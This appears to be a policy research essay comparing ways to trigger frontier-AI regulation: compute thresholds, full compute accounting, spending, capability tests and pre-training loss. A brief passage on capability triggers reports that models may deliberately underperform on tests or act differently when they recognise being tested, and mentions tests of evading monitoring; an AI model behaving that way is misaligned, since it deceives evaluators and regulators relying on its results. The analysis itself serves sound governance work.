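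Someone who favours a simple count could reply that mistakes near the threshold do little damage. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is likely to be about as capable as a similar one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, and a crude filter can't be expected to separate them reliably. This seems right as far as safety is concerned, but a company that could be fined a percentage of its worldwide turnover still wants to know whether the law applies to it.

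The tolerance also covers only errors in measurement. In the imaginary distillation project, the choice of counting rule changed the total by nearly a factor of five. If the rule excluded the teacher, averaging two estimates would not help, because both would leave it out.

### Whether to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues see no obviously correct place for the threshold, but they recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the present figure captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff could not examine them all properly. They also want the regulator to review the figure twice a year.

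Staffing is a constraint. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Erben and colleagues projected how many models the unit might face, counting those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their uncertainty ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

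Two other forecasts from 2025 extend further into the future. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They projected how much computation the world would use for AI, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models that developers publish each year.

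| Forecast | Threshold | By when | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. The number of regulated models may differ from both forecasts. Some models never reach the EU market, which would lower the number. Epoch AI also counts all the versions that a developer makes from one pre-trained model as a single model, but a regulator might count them separately, which would raise it.

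Both forecasts suggest that any fixed threshold will capture more models every year, so moving to 10^26 would reduce the regulator's load only temporarily. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which is close to what Erben and colleagues want. But a developer planning a training run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished. Erben and colleagues considered the same idea and worried that leading companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold.

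Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

Since then, the case for 10^26 has become weaker. The forecasts assume that the largest training runs will keep growing quickly, by a factor of 4.6 a year in Epoch AI's central scenario. But Transformer reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, and IT之家 reported that Anthropic kept most of its 2026 Claude models below 10^26. If other developers have done the same, fewer models will cross each threshold than forecast, and the regulator's workload is less of a reason to raise the threshold.

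Anthropic's disclosure also shows that a higher threshold of 10^26 would have missed some models at the frontier of capability, which are the ones Erben and colleagues want a regulator to examine. They had warned that the threshold might have to come down if training methods improved faster than compute grew, and that a lower one would also cover many older models.

### Catching what the filter misses

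A filter that misses a dangerous model does harm only if no other check catches the model. Erben and colleagues rely on this when they advise against lowering the threshold to catch every capable small model. In the EU, the other check is Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The Act lists criteria for this decision, such as the quality of the training data and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

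The Commission has several ways to find such models. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold must also document their training compute, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for the figures. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety and security. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

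This makes the reply fairly convincing for the EU, but the reply has one serious weakness. Compute is useful mainly because it gives a warning before training starts. The Commission gets no such warning about a model below the threshold and may not learn what the model can do until people are already using it, which could be too late if the harm is irreversible. The second route also takes up the time of the same small staff, so a higher threshold would reduce their work on notifications but leave them more models to find themselves.

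Wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out, because the provider can contest the classification, although its duties continue in the meantime. This favours a threshold somewhat too low over one somewhat too high, provided the Commission can deal with these challenges quickly.

The reply is weaker in California, where the threshold is already 10^26 and the legislature kept control of the definitions. If a count leaves out work that would have taken a model over the threshold, the state has no comparable way to cover the model.

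## The case for counting everything the developer spent

Casper and colleagues want regulators to count nearly everything that goes into a model, so that developers gain little by moving work outside the count. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers on compute thresholds, but places Casper and colleagues with Heim and Koessler among those who favour them if they are well executed. Heim and Koessler, however, would count only pre-training.

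Casper and colleagues set out seven principles for accounting standards, covering what to count, how to use cost and compute as triggers, what to exempt and what to report. The principles aim to make the standards harder for developers to game, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and let companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, a developer can try to exploit an exemption meant to protect safety work.

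### How much a narrow count leaves out

Developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. They made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

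These shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the gap in operations is probably smaller. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of the estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

Even so, a regulator that switched to a full count without changing the threshold would in effect lower it substantially. If each company divided its research spending among its released models in proportion to the cost of their final runs, each model's total would be roughly four to ten times the cost of its final run. If the ratio were similar for compute, a threshold of 10^26 operations would begin to cover models with final runs of somewhere between 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A full count therefore needs a higher threshold, but there is little data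 for setting one. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include only pre-training and post-training, according to its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

### Counting the work behind the model

Casper and colleagues oppose three of the exclusions that the Frontier Model Forum recommends: discarded branches, models that developers train separately, and repeated calculations. The first two exclusions could create large loopholes, because a developer could label costly experiments "discarded" or divide a product among several models that each stay below the threshold. Repeated calculations only save memory, and the best argument for counting them is that a developer working from chip records would not have to separate them out.

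A broad rule also covers new techniques better than a list does. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used AI models to generate whole training environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring criteria. Epoch AI notes that existing counting rules do not neatly capture this work. Under a broad rule, the developer would count it unless an exemption applied.

The European Commission has tried two ways of limiting a broad rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) set the limit partly by time, excluding prototypes, small test runs and other research before the large pre-training run. The final guidelines exclude research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Both exclude many experiments that a full count would include.

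Basic research is also hard to include in a full count. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to develop a training method, then applies it to ten models over two years. Assigning the whole amount to the first model would make its count far higher than those of the other nine. Assigning the whole amount to each model would count the same work ten times, and dividing it equally would require the company to know in advance how many models will use the method. Casper and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to assign such work.

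Financial accountants face the same problem and mostly avoid it. Under US accounting rules, companies generally record research as an expense in the year they do it, without assigning it to later products. A compute standard could similarly report general research compute on a separate annual line for the whole company. That compute would then be visible, but it would not count toward a threshold that applies to a single model.

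Erben and colleagues point out that even if a regulator could measure how much an auxiliary model had improved the final one, there is no reliable way to convert that improvement into a share of the auxiliary model's compute. A full count avoids this problem by recording everything the developer spent, whether or not the spending helped much. It measures resources more completely, but Epoch AI doubts that adding the missing items would be enough to produce a good proxy for capability, because researchers know little about how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact.

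### Why cost and compute need separate triggers

Casper and colleagues want separate triggers for cost and compute because a developer can often replace one with the other, for instance by using synthetic data instead of paying human writers.

The money spent on training data and the compute used to produce it can diverge widely, as some invented figures show. A developer that pays experts $50 each for a million worked solutions spends $50 million and uses hardly any compute. Another developer has a model with 100 billion active parameters write 50 million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, with 100 attempts at each solution. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^25 operations. It would cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or somewhat more in practice, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. A cost trigger of $20 million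 would cover only the first developer's data, while a compute trigger just below 10^25 operations would cover only the second's.

This works only if crossing either trigger is enough. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required a frontier model to cross both, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying below one of them.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of development, which excludes human labour. If payments to people who write training data count as labour, a cost trigger would leave out the expense meant to justify it. To include that expense, a standard would have to treat the data as a purchase, whether it comes from a contractor or the developer's own staff.

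### Exempting free and open resources

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave resources that are free and open to everyone out of the count. Without this exemption, a university that spent an afternoon fine-tuning Llama 3 405B would have to report more than 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly all of which Meta performed.

A developer could publish its own half-finished model and then leave what it spent on that model out of the count. One proposal to prevent this is to count the spending on anything the developer itself released in the previous six months. The developer could still wait seven months, but that is a long time in AI, and rivals could use the half-finished model in the meantime. The rule would also need to cover affiliated companies, or one subsidiary could publish the model for another to use.

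The European Commission counts the compute used to train open-weight models that a developer builds on, but it exempts the compute used to generate synthetic data if that data is public. Because the exemption has no waiting period, a developer could apparently publish its synthetic data and train on it the same day. A six-month waiting period would prevent this.

A more serious objection is that two identical models can get different totals. Suppose one company trains a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while another takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 and adds 3 × 10^25. The models could be equally capable and equally dangerous, but the second company would report only 3 × 10^25. Neither it nor the open model's original developer reaches 10^26, so neither would be covered, even though one could argue that each should answer only for the compute it spent. Exempting the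 original model's compute is easier to defend as a way to protect small developers and open research than as a way to estimate risk.

Outputs from another company's closed model are not free and open, so a full count would include the compute used to generate them. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax could only guess at the compute behind those exchanges, but the European Commission's consultation draft would have let a developer in this position use a reasonable estimate if it documented its method. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute behind synthetic data whether a developer buys the data or makes it, so that both kinds of developer are treated the same. Counting it in both cases would also treat them equally, but would rely on rougher estimates.

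### Exempting work that only reduces risk

The second exemption covers work a developer does only to reduce risks to society. Suppose training a model has taken 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and its developer is considering using another 4 × 10^24 to train it to refuse dangerous requests. If that extra training counts, it takes the model over the 10^26 threshold, which gives the developer a reason to skip it.

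Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work, which they think would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent and less useful. They point out that safety techniques are often hard to tell from those that improve capabilities, and can themselves make a model more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both less likely to give harmful advice and better at following instructions.

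Casper and colleagues concede that there is no clean division. The word "only" in their exemption reduces this problem, because work with a mixed purpose would still count in full. But it also shrinks the exemption, perhaps to little more than the evaluations and red-teaming that the European Commission already leaves out, plus some narrow refusal training.

Exempting safety work seems to make little difference to the total for now. In the week Anthropic measured, safety work took 6% of its research and development compute. If it took the same share of a single model's compute, exempting all of it would reduce a total of 1.06 × 10^26 to about 10^26. The greater danger is that developers would relabel ordinary post-training as safety work. A regulator could guard against this by capping the exemption at a few percent of the total.

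### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues want developers to submit an itemised report, not just a total. The table shows a simple example for an imaginary company that builds on another firm's open model. The figures are invented, but the compute costs use Heim and Koessler's price.

| Item | Cost | Operations | Treatment under a full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model used as the starting point | None | 6 × 10^25, by its original developer | Exempt as free and open |
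| Further training | $28 million | 4 × 10^25 | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | $7 million | 10^25 | Counted |
| Data bought from human writers | $60 million | Almost none | Counted |
| Experiments for this model | $14 million | 2 × 10^25 | Counted |
| Training only to refuse dangerous requests | $7 million | 10^25 | Exempt as risk reduction |

The company's counted total is 7 × 10^25 operations and $109 million, which is below a compute trigger of 10^26 operations but above a cost trigger of $100 million. Without the exemptions, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the company itself had released the open model three months earlier, the six-month exception would apply and the total would be 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

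Because the exempt items stay in the report, a regulator can question them or apply a different rule to the same figures. For example, it could get closer to the European Commission's count by adding the open model and removing most of the experiments.

Company accounts similarly list types of income and spending separately, so readers can check the total or calculate another one. But they don't record everything a compute count needs. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's prospectus gives what Z.ai paid outside companies for research compute, but does not separately report spending on its own hardware for research.

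At least one developer has already published something close to an itemised compute account. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the end-to-end training of its large model at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. It uses a separate utilisation figure for each stage of training. Assuming 30% throughout would have more than halved the total, and readers could not have spotted the error from the total alone. Continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning account for 85% of the operations. Continued pre-training starts from an existing model, and the total appears to leave out the compute that went into that model. An itemised report should state such omissions.

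Casper and colleagues concede that reporting would be a burden and could expose sensitive information. If a developer listed synthetic data or reinforcement learning separately, rivals could infer where it expects gains. Developers could send the details to the regulator in confidence and publish only the total, but holding their trade secrets would make the regulator a target for theft.

The burden depends on how much developers already record. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that many large companies already log their compute use by project and that cloud providers offer customers tools for tracking theirs. Erben and colleagues still expect regulation to require more formal records than companies keep now. The extra work is easier to justify for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute than for a small one, which might have to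 prepare much of the report just to learn that it is below the threshold.

### A general standard for compute accounting

CSET proposes a standard for counting compute, with uses well beyond AI regulation. It draws a comparison with financial accounting, where a company that uses several banks can still combine its records under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the standard US rules. Compute has no equivalent, and records can differ even between divisions of one company. CSET wants standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop the standard with companies that already track their compute use. It could help to assess the risks of larger models, and could also help companies manage budgets, measure environmental effects and show who has access to compute.

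Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks only that machine learning researchers consistently report how much compute they used. This would give regulators better data for setting thresholds, but it relies on researchers' goodwill, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their largest runs secret.

A general standard could specify how to record a training run, an experiment or a purchase of synthetic data. Legislators would still have to decide which records count towards a threshold. If the standard kept the items separate from the start, legislators could change that decision later without making every developer rebuild its records. The software for this is not ready, however. According to CSET, many existing tools only estimate compute use, and others work with just one supplier's systems.

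## The case for triggers other than compute and cost

Some critics think the resources used to develop a model are the wrong thing for regulators to measure, even if the record is complete. Some of them would rather regulate companies by their size, and others would regulate models by what they can do.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. At the time, Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* restates the case for policymakers. A year later, Erben and colleagues addressed most of the same problems in their study for the Joint Research Centre and conceded much of the criticism.

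Much of Hooker's evidence was that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

These comparisons measure model size in parameters rather than training compute in operations. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. Some of the improvement in small models may therefore have come from longer training, which counts toward a compute threshold. Hooker also credits cleaner data, distillation and better training methods, which let a developer get more capability from each operation.

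Erben and colleagues accept that a given capability takes less compute every year, but they argue that developers have tended to use the savings to train larger models instead of cutting their budgets. The leading models, on this view, still come from the largest training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar point when GPT-4 was current. However, some Claude models have now reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a fixed compute threshold does not reliably identify the leading models, though they may still be among the largest of their year.

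Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model without training it further. The model can write out its reasoning, produce several answers and keep the best, or search a database. A user could paste in a long document of sensitive biological data, and the training total would stay the same. Two months later, OpenAI released o1, which improves a great deal when given more time per question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this objection among the main threats to compute-based rules.

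Erben and colleagues agree that such techniques have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They still defend the measure, because the techniques seem to need a strong pre-trained model to work on and no better measure is available before release. Caputo (2025) suggested that developers might stop scaling up pre-training altogether, which would undermine rules that assume they will continue. Such a halt now looks unlikely. Pre-training loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the model-testing group METR.

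Hooker complains that nobody has shown why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and this is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators need to know what a model can do. Code-writing ability has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have improved erratically. Erben and colleagues agree that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and say it correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks. That may be enough for finding generally capable models, but not for finding models that could help someone make a pathogen.

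To address biological risks, Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. By mid-2024 one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded this threshold sixfold but did not seem much riskier than its predecessors. Hooker noted that a developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

There is less disagreement that FLOP is loosely defined, and the European Commission's guidelines have since closed some of the gaps Hooker described. But Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

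Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that covers, for example, the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index in which compute is only one measure. The EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income, similarly rises when incomes do. But AI developers could increase the number of models covered by releasing more small ones. If they release 200 models in a year, the top 5% is 10 models. Another 800 small ones would raise that to 50, although nothing has changed at the frontier. As with any moving threshold, developers also could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover their models.

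### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to find methods that use less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

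They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because the drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run. Some risks in AI development have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage security systems, or a developer might run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any one is alone.

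A company trigger also avoids some counting questions that are nearly impossible to answer. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the compute threshold. Under a compute rule, someone would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status, while a company rule would cover the developer either way. A company rule also doesn't depend on whether an update creates a "new" model, because the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

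However, the company trigger needs its own counting rules, including rules for affiliates. A developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This is convincing for a company that splits itself up to avoid the law, but less so for real partnerships. If a cloud company gives a start-up $600 million of computing in exchange for shares, and the start-up spends $500 million of its own money, the start-up exceeds the $1 billion threshold only if the law counts the value of the computing as spending.

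Whether a company crosses the line also depends on the period over which its spending is counted. A company that spends $900 million a year for two years on a single model stays below the line, even though it spends more in total than one that crosses it by spending $1.1 billion in one year and nothing in the next. A company that buys $2 billion of chips that last four years crosses the line in the first year if the law counts the whole purchase at once. If the law spreads the cost over the life of the chips, the company records $500 million a year and may never cross it.

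The law must also define AI work. The sample text covers activity intended to develop models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. It doesn't specify how to divide the cost of a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models at night, or whether to count safety research.

These problems are less serious than the equivalent problems with compute, because the leading companies spend far more than $1 billion. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than $250 million. No reasonable accounting rule would put OpenAI below the $1 billion threshold, and Z.ai would exceed it only if its other research costs were more than three times its compute bill. It is also harder for a developer to cut its research budget by four-fifths and stay at the frontier than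 to plan a training run that finishes just below 10^26 operations.

The same figures show that small developers, which a company trigger would miss, can release capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They also expect a spending threshold to need less frequent updates than a compute threshold. This is doubtful, because Anthropic's compute spending rose from less than half of the $1 billion threshold in 2023 to nearly ten times the threshold in a single quarter of 2026, although some of that spending went to serving customers.

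Revenue, which SB 53 uses alongside compute, is easier to check because large companies already have their accounts audited. But it is a weaker sign of AI work, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue, however advanced its models are.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A regulator could instead test the model. Article 51(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act already allows this, since it refers to indicators and benchmarks as ways to identify high-impact capabilities. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU could therefore still classify a distilled model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition as those capabilities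 change.

The simplest capability trigger is a score on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the leading models, so researchers combine many into an index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one that uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In the usual form of the method, a model's expected score is

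1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without taking the same tests, as long as other results link the tests together.

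Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale has equal steps. A rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150. This is less of a problem for a legal trigger than for a forecast, because a trigger only requires models to be ranked in the right order. However, the ranking depends on which benchmarks go into the index. A model that is excellent at biology but poor at everything else would get a low general score.

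Tests for specific dangers come closest to measuring what the law is meant to prevent. They can check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm.

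All capability triggers come late because they need a model to test, and Heim and Koessler regard them as a supplement to compute thresholds for now. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A law triggered by a 50% chance of success would then cover the model if testers allowed ten attempts, but not if they allowed only one. The testers' choice of tools and the time they allow per question can matter just as much. A capability trigger therefore needs detailed rules, as a compute count does.

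Those rules would have to change often. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A model may also underperform on tests deliberately. The developer may arrange this, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. On an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Anthropic's models scored from 3.19 for a small one to 2.67 for its largest. But IT之家 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks the models' greater awareness of being tested makes this improvement harder to interpret. A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping tests secret and letting outsiders run them. Even then, a low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model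 can hide an ability it has but can't complete a hard task without the ability.

### Pre-training loss as a shared measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare models by pre-training loss. Researchers calculate loss from the probability a model assigns to each actual next token in a text it has not seen. If that probability is always one half, the model's perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which in this case is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

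Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies would adopt the limits themselves, but a law could use the same measurements to decide which models need oversight.

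Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better data and algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with half the operations, its compute count halves but its loss stays the same. Developers can also measure loss before post-training, earlier than they can test the finished model.

Comparing loss between companies is difficult, though. OpenAI measures it on code from its own private codebase. A rival can't run the same test without that code, and if OpenAI published it, it could end up in training data and spoil the test. The choice of text also matters. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A company that specialises in literature or medicine might look weak for the same reason.

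Another problem is that loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, so that a compression program using either model would need 300 bits to store it. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model's loss is 1.2 bits per token and the second's is 1.5. The loss per byte is 0.3 bits for both.

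Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested using bits per byte for this reason, according to a collection of reactions on the blog thezvi. Microsoft was able to compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Bits per byte would correct for the tokeniser but not for the choice of text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that readers could compare its shape with OpenAI's, but not its height.

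Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit could stop a weaker model before a stronger one. Developers could also raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. For instance, leaving most code out of pre-training and teaching it later would raise the loss on a test made of code.

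Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki himself lists as a weakness of loss that it leaves out reasoning, and he proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss and add an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

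In an early example of such access, METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator that relied on auditors would itself need to see the redacted evidence, and would still need a trigger to decide which companies to audit.

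### Combining triggers

Three imaginary developers show how much depends on the way a law combines its triggers:

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 | Research spending above $1 billion a year | Dangerous ability found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with an efficient frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small company with a distilled model | No | No | Yes |
| Large company with an inefficient, mediocre model | Yes | Yes | No |

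A law that applied only when a developer met all three triggers would cover none of these developers, while a law that applied when a developer met any one trigger would cover all of them, including the company whose model seems harmless. The second law is safer if the initial duties are light and regulators can lift them later, as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute thresholds.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute test and its revenue test. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it can't extend the law to a company that the compute test has missed. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest several other combinations, including a law that covers a company if it crosses either a compute or a spending threshold. They also suggest using a compute threshold to select companies, then regulating each company's security and management as a whole. This would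 cover risks such as stolen training methods, but a company could still avoid the law by keeping its models below the threshold.

The EU instead combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it. The threshold gives developers a fairly predictable rule and the regulator an early warning, while the power lets the regulator act on evidence that no formula covers. In the table, this power matters most for the small company's model, because its developer spends too little to attract attention and a dangerous ability has no legal effect until someone tests for it. However, a company can't easily predict when the regulator will use the power.

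Loss could help the regulator decide which models to test, if developers all measured it on the same text, in bits per byte. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, but its model predicts text as well as models trained with five times as many. The developer may have found a better training method, distilled a larger model or left something out of the count. Any of these would be a good reason to examine the model before release.

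## How closely two counts of the same run agree, and who can check them

A developer and a regulator can agree on which training run to count and still arrive at different totals. One method estimates the total from the size of the model and its training data, and another from the chips that trained it. For Llama 3 405B, the first gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the second about 4.5 × 10^25. A shortcut that leaves out utilisation gives more than 10^26.

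### Counting from the model's size

The parameter-based estimate depends on how often the software uses each parameter. In the forward pass it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations for every token. The backward pass takes about twice as many. The software has to work out how to change the parameter, and also how the error depends on the input, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about two more operations, which makes six in all:

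training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, and Llama 3 405B uses all 405 billion for every token. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists about 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), implies 15.6 trillion tokens, so rounding the token count changes the total by 4%.

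The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it by adding 12 × the number of layers × the model's width × the length of the text in operations per token. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of pre-training, attention adds 8% to the operations per token. For texts of 131,072 tokens, it more than doubles them. Meta raised the length to 131,072 tokens in steps near the end of pre-training, over about 800 billion tokens.

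If all 800 billion tokens had been in texts of the full length, the total would be 4.35 × 10^25. This term counts comparisons between every pair of tokens, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Leaving out the unneeded half gives 4.07 × 10^25, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 in Erben and colleagues' detailed calculation. NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, apparently counts the comparisons in full. Its figure for training this model on one text of 8,192 tokens is 2.17 × 10^16 operations, 9% more than the simple formula gives.

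These differences are small, and Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula unless the hardware-based estimate is very different. That may change if developers start training mostly on very long texts.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta's model card combines the number of chips and the running time into one figure, 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format Meta used. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43%, with 41% for the main setup on 16,384 chips.

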